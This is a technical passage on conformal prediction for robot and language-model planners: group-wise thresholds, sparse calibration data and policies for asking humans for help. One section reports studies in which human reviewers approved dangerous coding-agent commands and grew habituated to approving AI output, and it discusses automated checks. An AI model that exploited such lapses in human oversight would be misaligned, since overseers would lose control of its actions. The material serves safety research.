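cutoff = b₀ + b₁ (if near a child) + b₂ (if it uses heat).

As before, the confidence threshold is one minus the cutoff. Quantile regression chooses b₀, b₁ and b₂ to minimise the total pinball loss over the calibration tasks. At α = 0.10, a task with score s and cutoff g adds 0.90 × (s − g) to the loss if s is above g, and 0.10 × (g − s) if s is below g.

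A small increase in b₁ raises the cutoffs only for tasks near a child. Per unit of increase, the loss falls by 0.90 for each of those tasks with a score above its cutoff and rises by 0.10 for each one with a score below. These changes cancel at the minimum loss, so 10 percent of the tasks near a child have scores above their cutoffs (ignoring scores exactly at the cutoff). The same argument for b₂ and b₀ gives 10 percent of the tasks that use heat and 10 percent of all tasks, even though these types overlap.

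Coverage on new tasks could still be lower, because the regression has been fitted to the calibration tasks. Gibbs and colleagues therefore add the new task to the regression. Its score is unknown, so the planner refits the regression for each option, using the score the task would have if that option were correct, and keeps the option if its score is no higher than the new cutoff. When the planner tests the correct action, the new task enters the regression exactly as the calibration tasks do, and exchangeability gives the guarantee. If the only weighting is a constant, this procedure is ordinary split conformal prediction.

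In practice, the computer only needs to find the highest score that would pass. That score depends on the types the task belongs to, not on the options, so a planner like KnowNo could compute it before the first step and use it throughout the task.

If the list has m groups, counting "all tasks" as one, the guarantee for a group that makes up a share p of tasks is

1 − α ≤ coverage on the group ≤ 1 − α + m / ((n + 1)p).

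The lower bound holds for any distribution of scores, while the upper bound requires scores that vary continuously. Both bounds apply to coverage averaged over calibration sets. A randomised version, which sometimes drops a borderline option, has coverage of exactly 1 − α.

With 400 calibration tasks and three groups, coverage on a type that makes up 20 percent of tasks is between 90 and 93.7 percent. Ten yes-or-no features require eleven groups, and the guarantee then also holds for the tasks without each feature. If each feature applies to half of all tasks, about 2,200 calibration tasks keep coverage less than one percentage point above 90 percent.

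The method still needs at least nine examples of each type. With only eight, each unit increase in that type's adjustment adds at most 8 × 0.10 = 0.80 to the regression's loss and subtracts 0.90, until the cutoff reaches the new task's score. The regression therefore always raises the cutoff to that score, whichever option the planner is testing, so the planner keeps every option.

### Two overlapping types

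Suppose 10 percent of tasks take place near a child but don't use heat, 10 percent use heat away from children, 10 percent use heat near a child and 70 percent do neither. The planner's confidence in the correct action is equally likely to be anywhere between a minimum and 1. The minimum is 0.60 for tasks of neither type, 0.40 for one type and 0 for both. If the engineers know all this exactly, the three methods give the following thresholds and coverage for a 90 percent target.

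| Tasks | Share | One threshold | Most cautious threshold | Fitted thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither type | 70% | 0.54, covers 100% | 0.54, covers 100% | 0.64, covers 89% |
| Near a child only | 10% | 0.54, covers 77% | 0.20, covers 100% | 0.41, covers 98% |
| Uses heat only | 10% | 0.54, covers 77% | 0.20, covers 100% | 0.41, covers 98% |
| Both | 10% | 0.54, covers 46% | 0.20, covers 80% | 0.18, covers 82% |
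| All near a child | 20% | Covers 62% | Covers 90% | Covers 90% |
| All that use heat | 20% | Covers 62% | Covers 90% | Covers 90% |
| All tasks | 100% | Covers 90% | Covers 98% | Covers 90% |

The fitted threshold starts at 0.64 and falls by 0.23 for each type a task belongs to. It gives 90 percent coverage on both types without raising the overall average. The most cautious threshold also reaches 90 percent on both types, but it is lower than the fitted one for nine tasks in ten, so the planner would keep more wrong options.

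Coverage is only 82 percent on tasks that, like the frying task, use heat near a child. Half of all tasks near a child also use heat, so the bound for rare types allows coverage as low as 80 percent on the combination. Engineers who want the full guarantee there have to add the combination to the list as its own group, which with only two features is equivalent to using four separate thresholds. With ten features, adding every pair brings the list to 56 groups. If each pair applies to a quarter of tasks, the permitted excess at 2,200 calibration tasks grows to about 10 points, so the bound no longer rules out a planner that keeps every option.

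### Multivalid prediction

Jung, Noarov and colleagues (2022), in *Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction*, had already fitted thresholds to overlapping groups with the same kind of regression, but without including the new task in it. Their method, BatchGCP, has a calibration-conditional guarantee that coverage on each group will be close to the target. But the permitted error shrinks roughly with the fourth root of the number of examples, so halving it takes about sixteen times as much data. The proof also assumes that scores don't bunch together at particular values.

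Gibbs and colleagues found in simulations that leaving out the new task noticeably lowers coverage when the number of fitted adjustments is 5 to 10 percent of the number of calibration examples. With 400 calibration tasks, that is 20 to 40 adjustments.

The problem largely disappears with plenty of data. Jung and colleagues simulated a prediction problem with ten yes-or-no features, each of which made the outcome noisier by a different amount. They calibrated on 15,000 examples and aimed for 90 percent coverage in each of 20 overlapping groups, one for each value of each feature. BatchGCP came very close to 90 percent in every group. A single threshold gave too little coverage to the noisier groups and too much to the others, while the most cautious threshold gave too much to nearly all groups. The results were similar when they predicted incomes from US census data for groups defined by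 race and sex.

*Length Optimization in Conformal Prediction* (2024) also tests 20 groups built from ten features. BatchGCP again came close to the target coverage on all of them, with intervals about as long on average as those from a single threshold. Covering overlapping groups therefore need not make intervals longer on average, since shorter intervals for easy cases can offset longer ones for hard cases.

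A planner could meet a group guarantee by keeping every option on some tasks and none on others. To prevent this, Jung and colleagues propose BatchMVP, which aims for the target coverage among tasks that share both a group and a threshold. It finds the combination of group and threshold with the largest coverage error, weighted by how common the combination is, shifts the threshold there, and repeats. In the simulation it took about 46 rounds on average and came within about one percentage point of the target on every group. The worst-case theory is much less practical, because its bound on the number of rounds assumes more than 450,000 calibration examples even in the most favourable case.

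*A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) describes a version of BatchGCP that includes the new task in the regression. This version then subtracts each task's fitted cutoff from its score and applies the usual conformal rank to the results.

### What richer families cost

The weightings don't have to be groups. An engineer could use the distance to the nearest child, so that coverage would not depend on an exact cutoff for "near". Gibbs and colleagues took a similar approach to predicting crime rates in US communities, using each community's percentage of Black, White, Hispanic and Asian residents as weightings. Their method reached the 90 percent target under all four, while a single threshold reached it only on average. Coverage also improved in communities where one group's share was especially high, although these communities were not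 among the specified weightings.

The method also extends to infinite families, such as all weightings centred on some point that fade smoothly with distance. The regression then needs a penalty to keep it from following every calibration example. Exact coverage is no longer possible, but the regression can estimate how far coverage around any point will miss the target. In the crime data, it predicted that coverage would be too low for communities with older residents and too high for those with high incomes, and the estimates matched the measured coverage at the two points checked. Engineers could use such estimates to find hazards missing from their list.

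Adding weightings can worsen the results. When Gibbs and colleagues added features unrelated to the outcome, the intervals grew longer and the largest coverage error increased. With n calibration tasks, a family of at least n + 1 independent weightings can fit any score the new task might have. Without a penalty, a planner with 400 calibration tasks and 401 such weightings would therefore keep every option and always ask for help.

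The family also has to be chosen in advance. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) argues that this requires precise knowledge of how the mix of tasks might change. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage* (2025) avoids a large family by looking for a simpler variable that indicates whether standard conformal prediction will cover a case too often or too rarely.

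### Language-model answers

Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) applied the approach to long answers from language models in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*. An earlier method by Mohri and Hashimoto splits an answer into separate claims and deletes those that score below a threshold, so that with 90 percent probability no false claim remains. That probability is an average over questions, and Cherian and colleagues found it substantially lower for subjects likely to be rare in the model's training data.

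In tests on medical questions, the method also deleted most of the model's claims, keeping only 24 percent at a 90 percent target. The tests used 100 random splits, each with 2,354 calibration examples. Cherian and colleagues raised the share kept to 39 percent by training a better score with a procedure that accounts for the group guarantees.

Their other remedy is to lower the guarantee when a question is hard. For a question about the shingles vaccine, a 90 percent guarantee would have required deleting almost the whole answer, while a 63 percent guarantee kept nearly all of it. They set the level for each question to keep at least 70 percent of the claims, which led to stated probabilities between 50 and 85 percent. These probabilities are calibrated by group, so among questions on one topic with a stated probability between 70 and 80 percent, 70 to 80 percent of the answers contain no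 false claims. A planner could likewise report only a 63 percent probability of covering the right action, although it would do better to ask for help when working near a stove.

*Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026) works with sets of whole answers, which is closer to KnowNo. A language model writes several answers to a question, a separate model scores them, and the system keeps those that pass a threshold, aiming to keep at least one correct answer. The paper's method, CFC, fits the threshold to features of the question, such as the average score of its sampled answers, used as a measure of difficulty.

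They compared CFC with a single threshold and with a fitted threshold without the conformal correction. The table gives coverage on the worst-covered group of questions, and its CFC figures are for the variant that lowers α to allow for an unlucky calibration set.

| Test | Target | One threshold | Fitted, no correction | CFC, cautious variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated questions | 90% | 57.4% | 84.3% | 89.1% |
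| TriviaQA (trivia) | 75% | 56.7% | 74.0% | 74.6% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 95% | 79.9% | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| Flickr8k (image captions) | 97% | 85.2% | 94.5% | 95.2% |

Most of the improvement comes from letting the threshold vary with difficulty. On the three real datasets, the correction and the lower α together add less than one point. The gain is larger on simulated questions, and Ye and colleagues credit the correction for it. Some other difference between the methods probably explains part of that gain, because adding one example to 10,000 calibration examples should hardly change a regression with few adjustable parameters.

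Coverage on the worst group stayed below the target in all four tests. For GSM8K and Flickr8k, this does not contradict the theorem, because the family there consists of quadratic functions of difficulty and does not include the five difficulty bands from which the table reports the worst. The extra theorem for the cautious variant is calibration-conditional, so it still averages over all questions.

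The main version of CFC also shortens each set after applying the threshold, which can remove the only correct answer. On TriviaQA, its coverage was 72.7 percent overall and 65.2 percent on the worse-covered of two groups, both below the 75 percent target.

### Limiting large errors without a list of types

Limiting the root mean square of the miss rate requires an estimate of the squared miss rate. Lee and Ren's procedure pairs the calibration tasks and draws a random weighting for each pair, such as one centred on a random point. If two independent tasks come from the same neighbourhood, the chance that the planner misses both is the square of the miss rate there. The procedure lowers the threshold until the weighted share of double misses, plus a small allowance for the new task, is at most α².

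At α = 0.10, no more than a quarter of the weightings can then have a miss rate of 20 percent or higher. The marginal guarantee would allow half. Lee and Ren also give a version that limits the average cube of the miss rate, which lowers the limit from a quarter to an eighth.

All tasks still share one threshold. Suppose the weightings pick out the invented planner's two task types in proportion to how common they are. The threshold of 0.40 breaks the limit, so the procedure would have to lower it to 0.10 for every task, and the robot would ask for help more than twice as often as with separate thresholds. Because of the allowance for the new task, the procedure also needs at least 200 calibration tasks at α = 0.10, and many more if the neighbourhoods are small.

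### When the mix of types is unknown

In *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) consider a system that moves to a place with an unknown mix of familiar types. A classifier estimates the probability that a new case belongs to each type. For each possible threshold, the system calculates the coverage on each type's calibration examples and averages these figures, weighted by the classifier's probabilities. It then picks the highest threshold whose average reaches the target.

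For the invented planner, a threshold of 0.40 gives high enough coverage only for tasks with at most about a 5 percent chance of being hazardous. Any task with a higher chance gets a threshold of 0.10, so doubtful tasks are treated as hazardous without a separate rule.

The guarantee is for average coverage in the new place, and it depends on the classifier. Wang and colleagues prove it for a perfect classifier. They also prove it for a classifier whose reported probabilities each match the actual frequency among the cases given that probability, within every mix that might occur. They argue that well-trained classifiers tend to come close to this weaker condition. But a robot that overlooks the metal bowl would still keep the high threshold.

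They also tried to do without type labels by giving more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new case. They kept only the most similar examples, because similar examples did not always belong to the same type. They support this version with experiments but do not prove that it guarantees coverage.

### Learned scores in robot planning

Another approach is to improve the nonconformity score so that a single threshold suits more kinds of task. In *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2025) did this for robots that use faulty sensors to plan paths around obstacles. Standard conformal prediction adds the same safety margin everywhere. The researchers instead trained a small neural network to set the margin at each point on the path, using 20 features such as passage width and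 obstacle density. They then used calibration data to shift all the margins by the same amount.

Across five simulated environments, the robot reached its goal in 91.5 percent of trials with learned margins and 87.8 percent with a fixed one. Learned margins made its paths 4.5 percent longer than those planned without a margin, while the fixed margin made them 12.2 percent longer. With learned margins, the robot spent slightly more of its path within 20 centimetres of an obstacle, 2.9 percent against 1.8 percent, because the network set smaller margins where it predicted low risk.

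Such a score may make coverage more equal between narrow doorways and open halls, but the common shift guarantees only average coverage, as does KnowNo's single threshold.

Engineers can combine a learned score with a group guarantee, because the regression of Gibbs and colleagues works with any score. On the crime data, Gibbs and colleagues started from scores that already adapted to each community. When they applied a single correction to all communities, coverage still deviated from the target under some weightings. The randomised version of their method removed those deviations, with intervals of about the same length.

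## What can be done for a task type with almost no calibration data?

Separate thresholds and fitted thresholds both need at least nine examples of a task type for a 90 percent target. With fewer, the planner keeps every option for that type. A robot may well have only two examples of tasks involving a deep fryer, or none. Its engineers can try to collect more examples or work without them.

### Asking every time

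The table compares five policies for the invented planner, whose tasks are 5 percent hazardous.

| Policy | Hazardous examples needed | Help rate, all tasks | Coverage, hazardous tasks | Silent errors on hazardous tasks, per 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold, 90 percent target | None | 8.0% | 35% | 325 |
| Separate thresholds, 90 percent targets | At least 9 | 11.1% | 90% | 50 |
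| Always ask about hazardous tasks | None | 12.6% | 100% | 0 |
| One threshold, lowered to 0.10 | Enough to find the 0.10 | 26.3% | 90% | 50 |
| One threshold, 99.5 percent target | None | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The 99.5 percent target needs no knowledge of the task types, but it makes the robot ask about everything.

If the robot always asks for help with hazardous tasks, the engineers don't need any hazardous examples with known correct actions. The robot asks for help on only 1.5 percentage points more tasks than it would if they calibrated for hazardous tasks. That is 150 extra requests in 10,000 tasks, of which 50 prevent silent errors and 100 interrupt the person over tasks the robot would have got right.

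Always asking for help on a rare task type raises the overall help rate only slightly. If the type makes up a share p of all tasks, and a calibrated robot would ask for help on a share h of that type, always asking raises the help rate by p(1 − h), which is at most p. The increase is close to zero if the planner does badly on the type, because h is then close to 1. For example, with the separate thresholds that Vangala and Navya computed for Oromo and Tigrinya, nearly every tweet went to a person anyway.

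Calibration is worthwhile when the task type is common. In the household where 80 percent of tasks are hazardous, the robot would ask for help on 81.6 percent of tasks under the always-ask rule, but on 57.6 percent with separate thresholds.

It is also worthwhile when the planner is usually right. If the invented planner were as good at hazardous tasks as at routine ones, a calibrated robot would ask for help on about 8 percent of them and get 7 percent wrong without asking. Always asking would then take 460 extra requests to prevent 35 silent errors, or about 13 requests per error, compared with 3 for the planner as it is. Whether preventing an error is worth 13 requests depends on the error, and conformal prediction doesn't determine this. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) makes this point about KnowNo, which guarantees coverage but not the best trade-off between requests and errors,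 and cites navigation research that assigns a penalty to each request.

### Recognising the type

The always-ask rule works only on tasks that the robot recognises as hazardous. If the robot mistakes a fifth of hazardous tasks for routine ones, and these mistakes are unrelated to the planner's confidence, coverage on hazardous tasks is 0.80 × 100 + 0.20 × 35 = 87 percent. If the planner is confidently wrong on all the tasks the robot misclassifies, coverage is 80 percent. Separate thresholds gave 79 and 73 percent in the same two cases.

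But false alarms lead to more help requests under this rule. If the robot also labels a tenth of routine tasks hazardous, it asks for help on 21.3 percent of all tasks, compared with 12.6 percent under separate thresholds. Treating doubtful tasks as hazardous, as advised earlier, therefore adds few requests with a calibrated threshold but many with a rule that always asks.

Some software agents avoid the recognition problem by tying the rule to an action. Anthropic's *trustworthy agents* gives the example of an instruction never to submit expenses without the user's confirmation. According to AARP, an American organisation for older people, when carrying out tasks in a browser, ChatGPT asks permission before it makes a purchase or sends an email. A robot's control software could ask whenever the next action would start the microwave. It would not have to recognise metal, but it would also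 ask every time it was about to heat something safe, such as a bowl of soup.

### Whether the person pays attention

The 100 percent in the table is coverage. It becomes success only if the person picks the right option, as KnowNo assumes.

Always asking and separate thresholds differ only on the 30 percent of hazardous tasks that the calibrated robot would do alone. The robot gets two thirds of those right, so always asking leads to fewer failures only if the person gets more than two thirds of them right.

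People can do much worse than that. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent that asked for permission to run commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

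Suppose the invented planner asked for help on hazardous tasks by proposing its top option for approval, and people caught 13.6 percent of its wrong proposals. Its top option is right on 28 percent of these tasks, so even if people corrected every mistake they caught, only 28 + 0.136 × 72 ≈ 38 percent would end well.

That is probably too pessimistic for a kitchen. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing permission requests with an automated check, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The form of the question also seems to matter. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent reject 3 percent of requests to run a command but 39 percent of the plans it presents for approval. When a robot asks "the plastic bowl or the metal one?", the person can't simply approve without reading. Under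 the always-ask rule, the robot has to list every option, because the wrong option may be the only one that passes the ordinary threshold.

Attention also seems to fade with experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that people who repeatedly review code written by AI agents came to approve more of it while writing 28 percent fewer comments. Some of this may be justified trust, but according to the paper, the drop in effort is too large for trust alone to explain.

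*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), which tested ways of presenting an agent's actions for approval, expects habituation to be the main risk when violations are rare. This is another reason to calibrate a planner that is usually right, since nearly all its questions would be unnecessary. In the paper's experiment, most of the reduction in unsafe approvals came from showing reviewers the relevant evidence at all. When a robot asks for help, it could similarly mention that one of the bowls is metal. But the paper warns that a confident but wrong summary could mislead the reviewer, so the robot's explanation might do harm if it had mistaken the metal bowl for a ceramic one.

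### Collecting hazardous examples

Labelling is rarely the obstacle. Ren and colleagues labelled 400 single-step tasks in 1.5 hours and 400 multi-step tasks in about 4 hours, or 13.5 and about 36 seconds per task. At those rates, labelling 100 hazardous examples would take about 23 minutes for single-step tasks and about an hour for multi-step tasks. Finding 100 hazardous multi-step tasks by labelling 2,000 random ones would take about 20 hours.

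The harder part is finding or staging the situations. For their experiments, Ren and colleagues wrote down a distribution of scenarios and drew the calibration tasks from it at random. Engineers who have such a distribution can draw more of the hazardous scenarios, but in a real kitchen someone has to set them up physically, for example by putting the metal bowl on the counter.

Nine examples would take only two minutes to label, but coverage would depend heavily on which nine were used. For this reason, *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) proposes replacing the marginal guarantee with a modified one for small calibration sets.

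Engineers who deliberately collect hazardous tasks also choose the mix of hazards, which may not match the mix in use. If no kind of hazard is more than k times as common in use as in the calibration set, and the examples of each kind are realistic, the miss rate on hazardous tasks is at most kα. Suppose the engineers draw stove and microwave tasks with equal probability, but 80 percent of the hazardous tasks in a home involve the microwave. Then k is 0.80/0.50 = 1.6, and a 90 percent target (α = 0.1) still ensures at least 84 percent coverage. If the engineers left out a kind of hazard that occurs in use, such as the deep fryer, k is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

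### Simulated and generated examples

A simulator or a language model can supply hazardous scenarios without the risk of a fire. *CommCP* (2026), a system in which several robots exchange messages about the objects they are looking for, calibrates on pairs of objects from 20 simulated scenes. The paper describes 20 scenes as adequate for an error level of 5 percent. Twenty independent examples exceed the minimum of 19 for that level, but they would leave a 12 percent chance of coverage below 90 percent. Many pairs from the same scene also provide less information about new buildings than the same number of pairs from different scenes.

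The larger problem is that the guarantee covers only tasks exchangeable with those in the calibration set. A language model prompted to write hazardous orders may produce mostly familiar ones, such as putting metal in a microwave, which a planner built on a similar model may handle easily. The threshold would then be too high for the hazards in real homes. Whoever writes the order also decides which action counts as correct, and real users might have wanted a different action.

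*Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference* (Bashari, Lotan and colleagues, 2025) combines a few real examples with many generated ones in a way that limits this damage. The method takes the cutoff score from the generated examples but keeps it between two limits set by the real scores. With 15 real examples, 1,000 generated ones, a 95 percent target and the paper's settings, the upper limit is infinite and the lower limit is the highest real score. The cutoff is therefore the 952nd of the 1,000 generated scores or the highest real score, whichever is greater.

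A new real task has a one-in-sixteen chance of scoring higher than all 15 real examples, so coverage is at least 15/16, or 93.75 percent, however bad the generated examples are. If the generated scores have the same distribution as the real ones, coverage is about 96.5 percent.

This guarantee comes entirely from the real examples, since a cutoff at their highest score would give 93.75 percent coverage by itself. When the 15 real examples happen to be easy, good generated examples help by raising the cutoff. With five real examples and a 90 percent target, the guaranteed minimum falls to 83 percent, and with no real examples there is no guarantee.

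Bashari and colleagues tested the method on photographs of 30 kinds of object, with a 95 percent target. Calibration on 15 real photographs alone gave sets too large to be informative, because a 95 percent target needs at least 19. Calibration on 1,000 generated images alone fell short of the target for some kinds of object. The combined method stayed within its theoretical limits and gave informative sets even for Siberian huskies, whose generated images differed a lot from real photographs. Another test, on data from the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, was more like the problem of task types. It used 15 recent cases per age group and 1,000 from an earlier panel, and the combined method came close to the 90 percent target.

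### Borrowing from similar types

The extra examples can also be real ones of another type. In a second version of the photograph test, Bashari and colleagues had 15 photographs of each kind of object and could borrow from 100 other kinds. For each kind, they borrowed from the 20 whose scores were most similar to its own. The guaranteed minimum still holds, even though the 15 photographs influence which kinds are selected.

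Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes*, merge the classes themselves:

1. They split the calibration set at random into two parts.
2. In the first part, they summarise each class by several points of its score distribution, such as the median and the 90th percentile, and use a standard clustering algorithm to group classes with similar summaries.
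3. In the second part, they compute one threshold for each cluster from all of its examples.

The table gives their results on ImageNet, a collection of photographs of 1,000 kinds of object, with the same nonconformity score as KnowNo and a 90 percent coverage target. The gap is the average difference, above or below, between a class's coverage and 90 percent.

| Average examples per class | One threshold: gap, set size | Separate thresholds: gap, set size | Clusters: gap, set size |
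|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.2 points, 1.9 | 7.7 points, 354 | 4.9 points, 2.5 |
| 20 | 5.2 points, 1.9 | 5.4 points, 23 | 3.9 points, 2.7 |
| 50 | 5.3 points, 1.9 | 3.4 points, 5.1 | 3.1 points, 2.6 |
| 75 | 5.2 points, 1.9 | 2.8 points, 4.2 | 2.8 points, 2.7 |

Clustering guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α on each cluster, but only 1 − α − ε on each class within it, where ε is the largest difference between the cumulative score distributions of any two classes in the cluster. Nobody knows ε exactly. If an algorithm wrongly merged the invented planner's routine and hazardous tasks, ε would be 58 points, since a threshold of 0.40 covers 93 percent of one type and 35 percent of the other. The guaranteed coverage for hazardous tasks would then be 32 percent.

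Clustering also does little for the rarest types. A class with fewer than nine examples in the first part has no reliable summary, so Ding and colleagues give it the threshold computed from all classes together. For the invented planner, that would return coverage on hazardous tasks to 35 percent. They recommend a single threshold when most classes have fewer than ten examples, clustering from about 20 examples per class, and separate thresholds once even the rarest class has about 100.

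*A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) describes how the same clustering can group task types instead of correct answers. But the method suits long lists of types. For a planner with seven task types and 20 examples of each, the rule that Ding and colleagues use to choose the number of clusters gives zero clusters. Engineers with a short list would have to decide themselves that, say, deep-fryer tasks resemble stove tasks, and the guarantee would then hold only for the two types combined.

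In *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025) take a weighted average of a class's own cutoff and one computed from all classes pooled together. They also offer a score that can weight errors by their harm. They tested the averaged cutoff on photographs of 1,081 plant species, many of them rare, with a 90 percent coverage target. A single pooled cutoff gave sets of 1.6 species on average but covered 421 species less than half the time. Separate cutoffs gave sets averaging 780 species. Moving 1 percent of the weight from each species' own cutoff to the pooled one reduced the average set size to 7.6. Averaging lowers the guaranteed overall coverage from 90 to 80 percent, though measured coverage stayed close to 90, and it gives no coverage guarantee for any single species.

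Without any hazardous examples, a planner's own cutoff for hazardous tasks would count as 1, which means a threshold of zero. If that threshold gets three quarters of the weight and the pooled threshold of 0.40 gets the rest, the weighted average is 0.10. This happens to suit the invented planner, but engineers couldn't know that without hazardous examples.

### Using the same examples twice

Some systems have few calibration examples because they use most of their data for training. Zhong and colleagues divided their Alzheimer's patients into ten parts, trained ten forecasting models, and scored each patient with a model that had not trained on that patient. This raised the typical calibration group from about 17 visits to 78. For patients who scored above 4 on the CDR-SB, a 0-to-18 scale of dementia severity, coverage under separate thresholds rose from 72.5 percent to the target of 95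 percent. The overall guarantee weakens to roughly 1 − 2α. KnowNo would gain nothing from this method because it does not train its language model on the calibration tasks, but a planner that fine-tunes its model might.

Zhong and colleagues also never let a group's cutoff fall below the pooled one. For a planner, the equivalent is to use the lower of the task type's own threshold and the pooled one. This helps when a type's few calibration examples happened to be easy, but it only ensures that the threshold is no higher than the pooled one, which was already too high for the invented planner's hazardous tasks.

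Together, the two changes reduced the share of high-risk combinations with too little coverage to 9 percent, from 44 percent with a pooled threshold and 71 percent with separate ones. The remaining shortfalls were in the smallest groups. Patients who scored above 4 on the dementia scale and also carried the APOE4 gene variant supplied about 12 calibration visits, and their coverage stayed near 91 percent, below the 95 percent target. With 12 scores, even setting the threshold at the highest one gives coverage of only 12/13, or 92 percent. Zhong and colleagues accept the lower coverage in such cases, but a robot can instead keep every option and ask someone which bowl to heat.
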